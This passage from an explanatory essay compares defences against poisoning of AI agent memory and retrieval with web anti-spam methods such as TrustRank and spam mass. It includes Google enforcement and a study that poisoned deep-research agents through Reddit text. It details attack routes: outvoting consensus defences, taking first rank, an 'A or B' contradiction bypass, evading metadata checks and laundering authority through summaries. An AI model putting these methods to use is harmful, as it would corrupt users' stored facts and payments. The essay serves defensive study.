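For that test, Shen and colleagues first replaced irrelevant documents with reworded copies of relevant ones. In the original search results, only 19–31% of documents, or about two or three in ten, contained the correct answer word for word, depending on the set of questions. An attacker with three documents might therefore already match or outnumber the useful honest ones. The honest majority in the test consisted partly of reworded copies, and an attacker would build a false majority the same way.

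### What defeats a majority in memory

In the example of the hotel's bank account, three planted records among five would defeat ReliabilityRAG. The planted records agree with one another, so they would form the largest group, and the system would discard the two correct records. Without the defence, the model would at least have received the conflicting records together.

Two planted records can be enough if the genuine ones disagree. Suppose two genuine records give the hotel's current account and a third gives an old one. The planted pair and the current pair then tie, and the system chooses the pair that contains the highest-ranked record, so an attacker wins by getting a planted record into first place.

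Shen and colleagues justify the preference for high ranks by arguing that search engines have fought manipulation for two decades, which makes the top positions hard to reach. Agent memory has no comparable protection. In Mem0, for example, MemPoison's planted record nearly always ranked first when a question contained its trigger.

A version of ReliabilityRAG for longer lists draws 20 random samples of two from 50 documents, with each document 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked above it. The model answers from each sample, and the system looks for the largest consistent group of answers. If an attacker controls 10% of the total sampling weight, roughly the top document's share, there should be at least a 97.9% chance that at least half the samples are free of planted text.

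In a test on RealtimeQA, however, a planted document in first place remained in the final selection for 61.4% of questions, compared with 12.3% for one in 25th place and 0.8% for one in last place. Shen and colleagues explain that discarding irrelevant documents increases the weight of a planted document at the top.

They also designed an attack on the contradiction test. If the true answer is A and the attacker wants B, the planted document makes the model answer "A or B", which the second model rarely treats as contradicting A. The attack raised the survival rate of first-place documents from 61.4% to 72.4%. It didn't lower accuracy, because the model usually chose A when it saw the other documents.

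An agent may be easier to harm in this way because it also takes actions. A planted record could give the hotel's correct account and add that the hotel wants a copy of every booking sent to a certain address. This doesn't contradict the genuine records, so a search for contradictions would not remove it. Shen and colleagues assume that a successful attack must produce an answer that conflicts with the honest ones, which is reasonable when the attacker wants to replace one answer with another.

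A-MemGuard, a 2025 defence for agent memory by Wei, Yang and colleagues, retrieves several related memories, has the model reason from each, and flags reasoning that departs from the consensus. It also keeps a second memory of lessons from the failures it detects, which the agent consults before it acts. Wei and colleagues report that the defence cut attack success rates by more than 95%.

The design should work well against one planted record among several genuine ones on the same subject. If three of five records were planted, they would form the consensus, and the second memory might then store a false lesson. Consensus also helps little with facts that appear in only one record, such as an allergy the user mentioned once.

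### Signs of coordination

Another approach is to check whether the records seem to have been arranged by one party. *MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, checks each batch of retrieved records in up to three stages. The first stage uses metadata and no language model to look for records that share a writer, arrived in a burst, or were written in similar contexts. Batches that look clean go straight to the agent, and a language model judges the borderline ones.

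The metadata accounted for most of the detection. When a language model judged individual records, its recall (the share of poisoned material it caught) was zero with Mistral-7B and 0.31 with Llama-3.1-70B. The metadata stage had a recall of at least 0.93 with either model. Across 12 attacks and 48 combinations of language model, retriever and dataset, the full system raised median recall from 0.30 to 1.00 and made 67.8% fewer calls to the language model that judged records.

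Deshmukh and Das limit false alarms with a statistical method called conformal prediction. They run the judge on *N* batches known to be clean and set its threshold so that the chance of flagging a new clean batch is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{1}{N+1} \approx 0.082$$

where α is the error rate the operator is willing to accept. An agent that makes 100 clean searches a day could therefore have up to about eight false alarms a day on average. The bound also assumes that new clean batches resemble those used to set the threshold. A memory in which users write in unusual bursts, for instance while planning a trip, might not meet this condition.

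An attacker can avoid the metadata stage by planting a single record, as MemPoison does, because there are no other records for it to overlap with. The judge must then catch it, and the low recall on individual records suggests it often wouldn't. An attacker who needs several records could send them from different accounts over several weeks, on different subjects. This takes patience and more identities, but the text of the records can stay the same.

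Secrecy might make these signals harder to avoid. Christiano (2016) notes in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* that many reputation systems rely on hiding their algorithms, staying out of high-stakes uses, or using side information to identify malicious users. An open-source memory system's rules are public, so its operator can't rely on hiding them.

### Personal and shared stores

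The main writers to a personal memory are the user, the agent and the connected services, and the operator can identify each of them. The operator can count the user's statements as one source and the records of a bank or airline account as another. The agent's summaries belong with the sources they summarise. An attacker therefore can't imitate the user by creating Sybil identities, and would have to take over one of the user's accounts.

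Emails and web pages are different, because anyone can open another email account or register another domain. An operator could treat all unknown senders and websites as one source when counting support for a claim, so an attacker with a thousand addresses would count only once. This rule may be acceptable for checking a bank account number, but it would make the agent worse at choosing hotels, because five independent reviews of a hotel would also count as one.

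In a shared memory, the effect of limiting each account to one vote depends on who can open an account. If the memory accepts only employees whom the company has verified, three false votes require three dishonest employees or three compromised accounts. If anyone can sign up with an email address, the limit does little, because one person can open many accounts. Zep keeps each user's records in a separate graph, so one user's poisoned message doesn't reach the others, and recommends reviewing anything before it enters a shared graph. These measures give up some of the benefit of shared memory, since the agents can't immediately learn from one another's users.

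Verifying identities still doesn't make sources independent. A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Wash-building in contribution protocols is not a Sybil problem*, describes real, distinct people who endorse one another's worthless work. Five employees could save the same false claim because they were paid to, or because they all read the same forged email. A limit of one record per person would admit all five records. To count the forged email only once, the memory software would have to trace each record to the email itself, not just to the employee who saved it.

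## Trust: spreading it from known sources and keeping track of origin

Counting each source only once limits what an attacker gains from extra identities, but it doesn't determine which sources a system should believe. People can judge a website fairly reliably, but a search engine can't pay them to judge every site. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) proposed having an expert judge a small number of sites and an algorithm use links to extend those judgments to others.

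### How TrustRank works

TrustRank assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones, because people who write useful pages have little reason to send readers to spam. The reverse doesn't hold. Spammers often link to good pages to make their own look useful, so a page gains no trust from its outgoing links. The algorithm has four steps:

1. It ranks sites by how useful they would be as starting points, or seeds. It does this by running PageRank with every link reversed, which favours sites from which a surfer can reach many others.
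2. An expert inspects the sites at the top of this list and decides which are good.
3. The good sites become the seeds and share a total trust of 1 equally. All other sites start with zero.
4. Trust flows along the links as score does in PageRank, divided equally among a page's outgoing links and shrinking by a constant factor at every step.

The division reflects the idea that people choose links less carefully when a page has hundreds of them. The shrinking reflects growing uncertainty, since a page three links from a seed is less likely to be good than a page one link away. The trust of page *i* is

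$$t_i = c \sum_{j \to i} \frac{t_j}{\text{out}(j)} + (1-c)\,d_i$$

where *d* is 1 divided by the number of seeds if page *i* is a seed, and zero otherwise. This is personalised PageRank with the seeds as the chosen pages. Gyöngyi and colleagues set *c* to 0.85 and repeated the calculation 20 times.

Suppose a university page and a library page link to each other. A spammer has posted a link to a casino in the library page's comments, and also runs a decoy page that links to the university. No page links to the decoy. If the university is the only seed, the equations are

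$$t_{\text{univ}} = 0.85 \cdot \frac{t_{\text{lib}}}{2} + 0.15, \qquad t_{\text{lib}} = 0.85\, t_{\text{univ}}, \qquad t_{\text{casino}} = 0.85 \cdot \frac{t_{\text{lib}}}{2}$$

| Page | PageRank | TrustRank |
|---|---|---|
| University (seed) | 0.134 | 0.235 |
| Library | 0.151 | 0.200 |
| Casino | 0.102 | 0.085 |
| Decoy | 0.038 | 0 |

The casino has 76% as much PageRank as the university but only 36% as much trust. It still has some trust because the comment is one of the rare links from a good page to a bad one.

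### Results on AltaVista's index

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the algorithm on AltaVista's search index from August 2003, which held several billion pages from 31 million sites. Their first list of possible seeds had a lot of spam at the top, because some spammers had copied an entire web directory along with its outgoing links. They took the top 25,000 sites and removed those that no major directory listed, which left about 7,900. They inspected 1,250 of these by hand and kept 178 as seeds. Each seed had to be free of spam and controlled by an identifiable organisation, such as a university or government body, because such sites were less likely to deteriorate soon.

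To evaluate the results, they sorted all sites by PageRank into 20 buckets, each with 5% of the total score. The first bucket held 86 sites and the last held 5 million. One of the researchers judged 50 random sites from each bucket, and 748 of the 1,000 were usable, including 135 spam sites. Almost 20% of the sites in the second PageRank bucket were spam, as were half of those in the ninth and tenth. When they sorted the sites by TrustRank into buckets of the same sizes, the top five contained almost no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank bucket fell seven buckets on average, while most good sites stayed where they were.

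TrustRank was less useful further down the list. Treating every site in the top ten buckets as good would have been right 86% of the time, not much better than 82%, the share of good sites in the sample. It would also have missed 45% of the good sites. More than a third of all sites had no incoming links, so they scored zero whether they were good or bad.

### Spam mass and distrust

Spam mass starts from PageRank and asks how much of a page's score comes from spam. Castillo and Davison explain that no search engine has a complete list of spam pages, so the method estimates the share that known good pages don't account for:

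$$\text{relative spam mass}_i = \frac{p_i - g_i}{p_i}$$

Here *p* is the page's PageRank and *g* is the part that comes from known good pages. The list of good pages must be about ten times as long as TrustRank's and more varied, because the method counts any score from a good page outside the list as spam.

The link farm in the section on authority, with 100 boosting pages and no outside links, gave its target a PageRank of 46.5/*N*. None of that PageRank came from good pages, so the target's spam mass is 100%. By the same formula, links from about 15 average good pages with no other outgoing links would add another 46.5/*N* and cut the spam mass to 50%. Links from good pages can therefore help a spammer disguise a farm as well as raise its target's score.

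A third method, called BadRank or anti-TrustRank, starts from known spam pages and spreads distrust backwards along links, because authors control what their pages link to but not who links to them. In the four-page example, with the casino as the only known spam page and the same *c*, the library gets a distrust score of 0.20, the university 0.17, the casino 0.15 and the decoy 0.07. The honest library scores worse than the casino because it links to the casino and because distrust keeps returning to it from the university. The example is too small to be typical, but it shows how a single comment can harm an honest site.

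Castillo and Davison cite research on trust between people in which a method that worked well passed trust along several steps but distrust along only one. With a one-step limit, distrust in this example would reach the library but not the university.

### Seeds favour their own topics

TrustRank favours the topics that have the most seeds. Wu, Goel and Davison, in *Topical TrustRank*, derive this from the formula. If *m* seeds fall into separate topics, with *mₖ* seeds in topic *k*, then

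$$t = \sum_k \frac{m_k}{m}\, t^{(k)}$$

where *t*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the trust calculated from topic *k*'s seeds alone. A spam page that gets a link from a sports site may therefore outrank a good page about image processing, simply because there are more sports seeds.

Their solution calculates trust separately for each topic and adds the results with equal weight. They tested it on about 350,000 Swiss sites, with 20,005 seeds from a web directory and 3,589 sites that a search company had labelled as spam. The top ten of 20 buckets contained 90 spam sites under PageRank, 58 under TrustRank and 42 under the topical version. Refinements such as using finer topics and removing weak seeds reduced this to 33. When the seeds were split into random groups of the same sizes instead of by topic, an average of 54.9 spam sites remained, so most of the gain came from the topics.

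Equal weights also raise spam pages in small topics. A large seed list brings errors too, and 95 of the labelled spam sites were listed in the directory that supplied the seeds. Even with 194,000 seeds, trust never reached about 80% of the pages in a crawl of 65 million.

### Buying, hijacking and renting a reputation

Spammers can get trust from good sites without persuading anyone that their pages are good. One way is to buy links, which Google bans when the purpose is to improve rankings. The ban includes sending someone a product in exchange for a review with a link, but Google allows paid links that are labeled "nofollow" or similar. Hackers can also break into a site and add hidden links.

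Spammers also buy the expired domain names of reputable sites. Google gives the example of casino content on a former elementary school's site. Other sites may still link to the school's address, and an algorithm that uses those links would keep passing trust to the new owner's site.

Site owners can also rent out their site's reputation. Google generally assumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its domain, so a casino guide may rank better on a medical site than on its own site. Google's site reputation policy covers outside content that a site publishes mainly for this advantage.

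On 30 August 2026, Google stopped manually demoting such pages under the policy for users in the European Economic Area, in an attempt to settle a case under the EU's Digital Markets Act, according to *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Publishers had complained that the policy reduced their advertising income (medianet, *Google ändert Spam-Richtlinien nach Druck der EU-Kommission*, 2026). Within the area, Google may now treat the pages as separate from the main site, so the casino guide competes with other casino pages on its own merits.

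Agent memory needs a similar separation. If an agent reads a hotel review on a well-known travel site, the claims come from the reviewer, not the site. If the memory record named only the site as its source, the agent would trust an unknown reviewer as much as it trusts the site.

### Derivation instead of links

The links in memory systems such as A-MEM and Graphiti are a poor basis for trust, because they connect related records whether or not anyone has vouched for them. The user's own records about Lyon may therefore link to a stranger's email about Lyon, which breaks TrustRank's main assumption.

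In agent memory, the closest match to a web link is the derivation of one record from another. A summary comes from an episode, which comes from a message or web page, and trust can follow this chain. Every derived record has a source, so an operator who gives each source a trust level when its text arrives can work out a level for every record. TrustRank can't score pages that no trusted page leads to through links.

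But derivation isn't endorsement. When trusted pages link to a site, several authors have chosen to send readers there, so it makes sense to add up their trust. A user who types a message hasn't approved the summary that later combines it with a stranger's email. One bad input can supply the harmful part of a record however many good inputs surround it. A derived record therefore deserves no more trust than its least trusted input:

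$$T(r) = \min_{i \,\in\, \text{inputs}(r)} T(i)$$

Suppose an agent writes a trip summary from three inputs: the user's message about staying at a Lyon hotel (trust level 0.9), the hotel's booking confirmation (0.8), and an email from an unknown sender that gives a new bank account for the deposit (0.1). The agent later writes a payment note from this summary and the user's instruction to pay all deposits (0.9).

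| Rule for combining trust | Trip summary | Payment note |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, multiplied by 0.85 as in TrustRank | 1.53 | 2.07 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Highest input | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Lowest input | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Under the TrustRank rule, the note with the attacker's bank account ends up with more trust than anything the user wrote. An attacker could exploit this by getting a false claim into a session full of trustworthy material. Castillo and Davison report that using the highest input instead of the sum improved TrustRank on the web. Here, that change would give the attacker's account the same trust as the user's words.

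The lowest-input rule can also set trust too low. The hotel dates in the summary get a trust level of 0.1 even though two good sources support them. The software could avoid this by storing each claim as a separate record with its own inputs. The dates would then get at least 0.8 and the bank account 0.1. However, this requires knowing which input each claim came from, which is hard when a language model writes the whole summary at once.

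The rule also needs an exception for independent support. If the user has said that their sister lives in Marseille and a stranger's email later says the same, the email isn't an ingredient of the user's statement. Taking the minimum of both would let an attacker discredit a true fact by repeating it. The software should instead find the lowest input within each derivation, then use the derivation with the highest result:

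$$T(r) = \max_{D} \, \min_{i \in D} T(i)$$

Each *D* is a set of inputs that is enough on its own to support the record. The record about the sister keeps its trust of 0.9, while the payment note stays at 0.1 because the email is its only source for the new account. These rules rest on an argument about how derivation works, not on experiments.

### How summaries launder authority

Software can apply such rules only if it remembers where each claim came from, and summaries often lose this information. Zep calls the result authority laundering. In the hotel example, it could happen in four steps:

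1. An unknown sender writes that the hotel has a new bank account.
2. The memory software stores the account as a fact about the hotel, without recording that it was only a sender's claim.
3. A session summary lists the account beside the dates that the user gave.
4. Weeks later, the agent relies on the summary, which it wrote itself.

If the system judges a record by its writer, it now gives a stranger's claim the same trust as the agent's own. The attacker acted only in the first step, and the later steps are ordinary memory processing.

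Zep adds that a derived record can outlive its source and keep the false claim in different words. An investigator who searches for the original email or its exact wording would miss that record. The pointers stored with each reflection in *Generative Agents* would help, but the scoring rule doesn't use them.

### Labels that follow a claim

In Zep, the application labels each episode when it arrives with details such as the type of source and whether anyone has reviewed it. Zep copies these labels to every fact, entity and summary derived from the episode and returns them with search results. The application must base the labels on the authenticated route by which the text arrived, never on the text itself or a model's output. Otherwise an attacker could write the label, as in MemoryGraft, where planted records were marked "validated" in their own text.

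The application can then set different requirements for different tasks. An ordinary conversation might draw on every source, while a search that informs a payment decision might accept only reviewed ones. On its Enterprise plan, Zep can also tie such a rule to an agent's login key. An agent whose key covers only the customer database can't read facts from the web. A fact drawn from both sources carries both labels, so the agent can't read it either.

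This is a yes-or-no version of the lowest-input rule, and it seems to have the same problem with independent support. Zep lists every episode that contributed to a fact. If a web page repeated a fact from the customer database, the page's label would presumably join the database's and hide the fact from that agent. An attacker could use this to suppress a true record. Zep can report what a rule would block without enforcing it, which would help an operator see how often honest repetition would hide facts.

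When an episode is deleted, Zep also removes a fact drawn from it only if no other episode supports that fact. Deleting a stranger's episode therefore doesn't remove a true fact that the stranger happened to repeat from elsewhere in memory. But if the agent repeated a planted claim in a later session, the new episode may count as support and keep the claim in memory. MemoryDojo found many such copies. Deleting an episode also doesn't rewrite the names or summaries of entities that it shares with other episodes, so the planted wording may survive there. Until a full repair, an operator can change the episode's labels so that filtered searches leave it out.

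Zep's account describes its product's design but includes no measurements of how well the labels work. The labels also can't distinguish between claims within a mixed episode, because everything derived from the episode gets the same labels.

### Trust as one signal among several

An operator could also use trust levels in the ranking itself. In the rent example from the section on freshness, a planted bank account scored 2.20 and the true one 1.58. If the planted record has a trust level of 0.1 and the true one 0.9, adding trust as a fourth signal of equal weight raises the scores to 2.30 and 2.48, so the true record ranks first. But if the attacker rewords the planted record to match the true one's relevance and importance, its total rises to 2.65 and it ranks first again.

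Multiplying the original scores by trust works better here. Even after the rewording, the planted record scores 2.55 × 0.1, or about 0.26, while the true one scores 1.58 × 0.9, or about 1.42. The attacker can no longer make up for low trust with small gains in other signals. But useful records from unknown senders will rarely reach the top, even when the user has no better source.

### Origin is not truth

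These methods show where a claim came from, not whether it is true. Zep acknowledges that a compromised account is still an authenticated one. If an attacker takes over a colleague's email account, every message from it gets the colleague's trust level, and the lowest-input rule doesn't help because all the inputs look trustworthy. An expired domain creates the same problem in memory. If a hotel closes and someone else buys its domain, the new owner can send email from an address the agent has trusted for years.

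The objection is correct, but tracking origin still makes an attack harder. An attacker who wants a false bank account to count as trusted must take over a trusted source, which usually takes more than sending a message. If origin isn't tracked, a stranger's email can compete with the user's own statements. Like Zep's arrival times, a record of origin also helps with repair, because it shows which records came from the compromised source.

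An honest user knows their own seat preference but may misremember a hotel's bank account, so a single trust level for everything they say is too crude. Topical TrustRank suggests giving each source a separate level for each subject. Zep similarly lets the application decide which sources may change which fields. The hotel's own booking system could then override the user on the bank account but not on the seat preference.

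This doesn't help with facts that only the user knows. Castillo and Davison describe a method for Wikipedia that rates the text as well as its author. If a passage survives another person's edit unchanged, the method counts this as that person's approval and raises the passage's trust score. An agent could similarly show the user a stored fact before relying on it and ask for corrections. That should catch many planted records, but a user who gave the wrong date for their sister's move may well confirm the mistake.

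## Detection and punishment: what search engines can do that memory operators often cannot

Spammers can game every ranking signal described so far, so search companies also look for offenders and punish them. When a company learns to detect one trick, spammers try another. The company only needs to catch spammers often enough, and penalize them heavily enough, to make most spam unprofitable.

### How Google enforces its rules

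Google finds violations with automated systems and, where necessary, human reviewers. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. If a reviewer imposes a penalty, called a manual action, the site's owner can fix the problem and file a reconsideration request. Some disputes under the site reputation policy can then go to mediation. Users can report spam, but Google uses the reports mainly to improve its automated systems. Google also says it may act against kinds of spam that its policy doesn't list.

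Google's automated spam-detection systems run constantly, and Google announces a spam update when it makes a notable improvement to them. One of these systems, SpamBrain, uses AI. In a December 2022 update, Google used SpamBrain to detect sites that bought links and sites that existed to pass links on, and cancelled the effect of those links (Google, 2022).

Penalised sites recover slowly. Google tells owners that fixing violations may help once its systems have detected, over a period of months, that the site has changed. When Google removes the ranking benefit of spammy links, the site can't regain it.

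### The spam updates of 2026

Google completed four spam updates between March and early October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion*).

| Update | Start | End | Duration | Days since the previous start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 24 March | 25 March | 19.5 hours | – |
| June | 24 June | 26 June | 2 days | 92 |
| August | 18 August | 21 August | 3 days | 55 |
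| September | 24 September | 8 October | 13 days, 16 hours | 37 |

*Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes spam cycles as having shrunk to 37 days, which matches the last gap in the table. That figure is the time between Google's upgrades to its detection, not how long a spam page survives. The automated systems can catch a page between updates, and a page can also survive several updates.

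The closest evidence on survival concerns self-promotional lists, in which a company ranks the "best" products in its market and puts its own first. Search Engine Roundtable reported that early in 2026 the search consultant Lily Ray looked at lists that had ranked very well and found that most of their gains had vanished within about a month. Google had not confirmed any update aimed at them. Ray later tested 100 searches for business software and found that Google's AI answers often cited such lists but left the company that published the list out of the recommendation 83% of the time. Rijo notes that Ray has a commercial stake, since consultants sell audits and recovery work to penalised sites.

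Google doesn't say which sites a spam update affected or how many searches it changed. Ordinary ranking changes can have similar effects. For example, Taylor (2026) reports in *The Panda-Style Update Happened* that Google's November core update reduced the visibility of templated sections of some sites.

### What makes punishment work

A rough formula shows why speed and penalties both matter. A spammer's expected profit from a page is

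$$gT - C - pL$$

where *g* is what the page earns per day, *T* is the number of days it keeps its rank, *C* is the cost of making it, *p* is the chance of a penalty, and *L* is what the spammer would lose through the penalty.

Suppose a page costs $500 to make and earns $50 a day. It makes $4,100 if it lasts 92 days and $1,350 if it lasts 37. Now suppose a real business publishes it on a site that brings in $10,000 of honest trade, with a 20% chance of losing that trade. The expected penalty is $2,000, so the page still pays if it lasts 92 days but loses $650 if it lasts 37. A spammer with a throwaway domain has almost nothing to lose and profits either way. (All the amounts are invented.)

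Many attackers on agent memory can replace a blocked identity easily, like a spammer with a throwaway domain. If an operator blocks the email address that sent false bank details, the attacker can create another. The attacker may also need only one payment, so removing the false details after one month instead of three does little good if the rent is due next week. If the message came from a hijacked account, blocking that account punishes its owner. The web has the same problem, and Google warns site owners that pages added by hackers can harm their site's performance in search.

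The companies that Microsoft caught using "Summarize with AI" buttons are different because they are identifiable businesses with customers. An assistant's provider could refuse to store recommendations from their websites, and the companies would have a reason to care.

Search enforcement also depends on many people seeing the same page. A spammer needs visitors, and any visitor can report the page. The search company can also compare it with billions of others and notice, say, that a thousand domains carry the same text. A personal memory is private, so the operator of one agent may see an attack once and have nothing to compare it with. The user usually sees only the agent's answer, so they can report a strange answer but not the planted record behind it.

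Appeals are also harder in agent memory. Google notifies site owners when it takes a manual action against their site. But if memory software wrongly blocks a hotel's booking message, the hotel never finds out, and the user may learn of it only when they arrive without a reservation.

### Secret rules and public results

Google keeps the details of its ranking rules secret, but everyone can see the results. In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017) tested how much authors can learn from results alone. Fifty-two students wrote texts of up to 150 words for 31 queries, with five students competing on almost every query. A program ranked the texts in each of eight rounds. From the second round on, students saw the previous ranking before revising their texts, but they didn't know the ranking function or the features it used.

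Students who lost at first and later won had learned by copying, gradually making their texts more like those of earlier winners, for example in the share of query words they used. Few students held first place for more than three rounds in a row.

Raifer and colleagues then trained a program to predict which of the previous losers would win next, using only changes in the texts. Because the program picks one winner per query, its F1 score of 0.752 means that about 75% of its picks were right, compared with 24% for random picks. Its accuracy of 87.8% is less informative, since calling every text a loser would have scored 75.3%.

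A mathematical model in the same paper explains the copying. In the model, each possible text is a point on a line from 0 to 1, and authors assume that the score rises to a single peak and then falls. If a text at 0.6 beats one at 0.2, the peak can't be at 0.2 or below, because the score would then fall from 0.2 to 0.6 and the text at 0.2 would have won. The losing author should therefore move towards the winning text, but only as far as the nearest point that could still be the peak, because changing a text takes a little effort, and the winning author should change nothing.

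Raifer and colleagues prove that these strategies form a minmax regret equilibrium, in which each author minimises the most they could lose by not knowing the ranking function. The strategies are stable, but the texts keep changing as authors learn more. The ranking function in the contests did not have a single peak, yet the students behaved much as the model predicts.

Agent memory often reverses what search engines keep secret and what they make public. Anyone can read the code of an open-source memory system, but only the operator of a particular store can see what it holds and what its searches return. An attacker therefore can't copy records that already rank well. But the attacker can install the same software, fill it with invented records and try hundreds of wordings before sending one. The optimised texts in MemoryDojo came from such trials. Researchers simulate web competitions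 in a similar way with *CSP* (2025), in which automated agents compete for rank.

An operator running open-source software can still keep private details such as the signal weights, the number of results and any detection filter. This would make an attacker's rehearsals less accurate. It is weak protection on its own, however, because MemPoison's triggers worked with many embedding models other than the one the attacker had used.

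Openness also has a benefit. Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Competitive Search*, point out that published attacks on encryption have led to better encryption, but that the same has not happened in retrieval research. Operators can test attacks on their own memory systems as easily as attackers can.

### Does the contest settle down?

If authors keep rewriting their pages, the rankings keep changing. In a stable outcome, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, no author can gain by changing a page while the others leave theirs alone. Kurland and Tennenholtz study legitimate optimisation rather than spam, but authors respond to rankings in both cases.

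Whether competing authors reach a stable outcome depends on the theory's assumptions. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2018) proves that they do if they keep making changes that benefit them and the engine ranks by relevance. Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023), in *The Search for Stability*, assume that authors also want to stay close to their original pages, and find that ranking by relevance then often doesn't lead to a stable outcome. Reinman and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, study engines that favour varied results. They find that two representative methods don't always lead to stability, and that there is a trade-off between a varied collection of pages and a stable one.

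*Competitive Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) studies document authors who target several queries at once and proves that a stable outcome may not exist. In experiments, document authors found it harder to rise for several queries when a neural network did the ranking than when an older type of program did. This case is the closest to agent memory, where attackers often have to cover many requests the user might make.

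Even a stable outcome can be bad for readers. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* proves that ranking strictly by relevance can be worse than another rule once authors respond to it. Kurland and Tennenholtz give the example of a page that covers a common topic, A, and a rare one, B. If the page ranks badly for A, its author may delete the material on B to focus the page on A, which leaves no page covering B.

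The proposed remedy is randomised ranking. When two pages are almost equally relevant, the engine sometimes ranks the page with more varied content first. Suppose 90% of queries concern topic A and 10% concern topic B, and only the first result earns anything. One author writes only about A, and the other covers both.

| Ranking rule | Second author's share if the page covers both | Second author's share if it covers only A |
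|---|---|---|
| Strictly by relevance | 10% | 45% |
| Varied page first in 40% of A queries | 46% | 45% |

Under strict ranking, the second author drops B. With a 40% chance of a swap, the second author keeps B. The first author also has no reason to change, since copying the varied page would lower that author's share from 54% to 50%. The drawback is that 40% of people asking about A see a slightly less focused page first.

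In memory, randomness would help mainly against planted records that crowd out honest ones. Suppose five planted records score slightly higher than five honest ones, and the agent reads only five. A fixed ranking returns only the planted records. Choosing five of the ten at random returns at least one honest record 99.6% of the time, but it returns at least one planted record just as often.

Randomness can also help an attacker by letting in a planted record that would otherwise have just missed the cut. If such a record enters the results in 20% of searches, it has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in ten searches. A web spammer earns little from an occasional appearance, but one may be enough for an attacker who wants a single bank transfer.

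### Penalties that also hit good content

Honest authors use some of the same techniques as spammers, so heavier penalties aren't always the right response. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) models this problem for search tools that write an answer and cite sources. In each round of the model, authors see the platform's current defence and rewrite their pages. The platform sees only the text before and after the rewrite, and must judge whether the changes are improvements or manipulation.

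Near a stable outcome, the platform's best penalty is

$$\alpha^* = \max\left(0,\ \frac{B - F\rho}{Q + \gamma}\right)$$

Here *B* measures how strongly a small penalty reduces citations of the rewritten pages, ρ is the correlation between manipulation and real quality, and *F* combines several terms that determine the harm from penalising good content. *Q* and γ make large penalties less attractive. If *B* is 0.3, *F* is 0.5 and *Q* + γ is 1, the best penalty is 0.3 when manipulation and quality are uncorrelated and 0.1 when their correlation is 0.4. Once the correlation reaches 0.6, the platform does best with no penalty.

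Xu and colleagues also reward rewrites that make checkable facts easier to find. A page about earphones gets credit for stating the battery life if the original version supports the figure, but none for adding "industry-leading". The credit offsets the page's suspicion score. In tests on three sets of queries, this mechanism beat the strongest alternative by an average of 12.1 percentage points on a combined measure of defence and usefulness.

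The theorem applies well to fluent memory attacks. A false preference that is clear, specific and relevant to future tasks has the same features as a useful true one, so penalising those features would hurt both. The reward is harder to transfer to agent memory because it needs an earlier version of the text for comparison. A planted email usually has no earlier version, and there may be nothing to check a fact against if only the user knows it.

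### Planted text in deep-research reports

Demoting a site doesn't help much when the site is good and only one comment on it is bad. Southern (2026) makes this point in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, using a study from Cornell Tech. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested agents that run many web searches and write a report with citations.

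The agents' searches vary from run to run but often return the same pages. Zhang and colleagues ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and restaurants, through three open-source systems. Pages where the public can post, mostly on Reddit, made up 17–23% of the addresses the systems retrieved. Some of these pages came up repeatedly within a topic, so an attacker could choose a page without knowing a user's exact question.

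In the main test, Zhang and colleagues picked the most frequently retrieved page of this kind for each system and topic, and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to its search excerpt. They changed the search results before they reached the agent, so they didn't post anything on the live web. The table gives percentages.

| Outcome | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
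| Search returned the altered page | 60.6 | 76.2 | 57.4 |
| Report cited the page | 60.6 | 55.2 | 34.4 |
| Report named the invented item | 30.7 | 37.1 | 21.7 |
| Report named it when the search had returned the page | 50.6 | 48.6 | 37.8 |

The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cited the planted text. In the detailed results, that range is the share of reports that named the invented item when the search had returned the page. Across all runs, 34–61% of reports cited the page and 22–37% named the item.

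The attack still worked when the agents read whole Reddit threads. With about 130 words added to the end of up to three threads per topic, the planted text made up only 0.5–3.9% of what the agents retrieved, but 18–31% of reports named the invented item. In Co-STORM, one citation during the research was enough to keep the text in the knowledge base that the final report draws on, which makes this a short-lived version of memory poisoning.

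After an early draft of the paper drew publicity, moderators of Reddit groups on medical supplements said they were already facing such attacks, and they changed their moderation. Zhang and colleagues then tested 460 questions about supplements, and a made-up compound appeared in 10% of the reports.

None of the defences Zhang and colleagues studied was satisfactory. The simplest was to block eight sites that host public posts. In Co-STORM, this cut the average number of sources per question from 12.5 to 10.2, and a model's quality rating of the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers suspect that the rating does not measure what readers value in first-hand advice. The block also does not cover other sites where the public can post.

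They also calculated how many extra model calls it would take to have a language model screen retrieved texts, but didn't test how well the screening would work. Screening only public posts would add 7–11% to the number of calls, and screening every retrieved text would add 33–61%.

Perplexity filters, which discard improbable text, failed because the planted text was more fluent than real Reddit posts. They would have removed genuine posts and kept the planted ones.

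The last approach was to look for reports that seemed out of place. Poisoned reports had an average similarity of 0.86–0.89 to the clean report on the same question, while clean reports on different questions within a topic had a similarity of 0.72–0.80 to one another. This comparison makes the attack look harder to spot than it may be, because reports on the same question should be more alike. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a better baseline. But an operator facing a real attack has no clean report to compare with.

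Zhang and colleagues did not run the attack on OpenAI's or Google's deep-research products, because they would have had to publish the text on the live web. A real attacker would be willing to do that, but moderators might notice the tests. With an open-source system, the attacker can test in private.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

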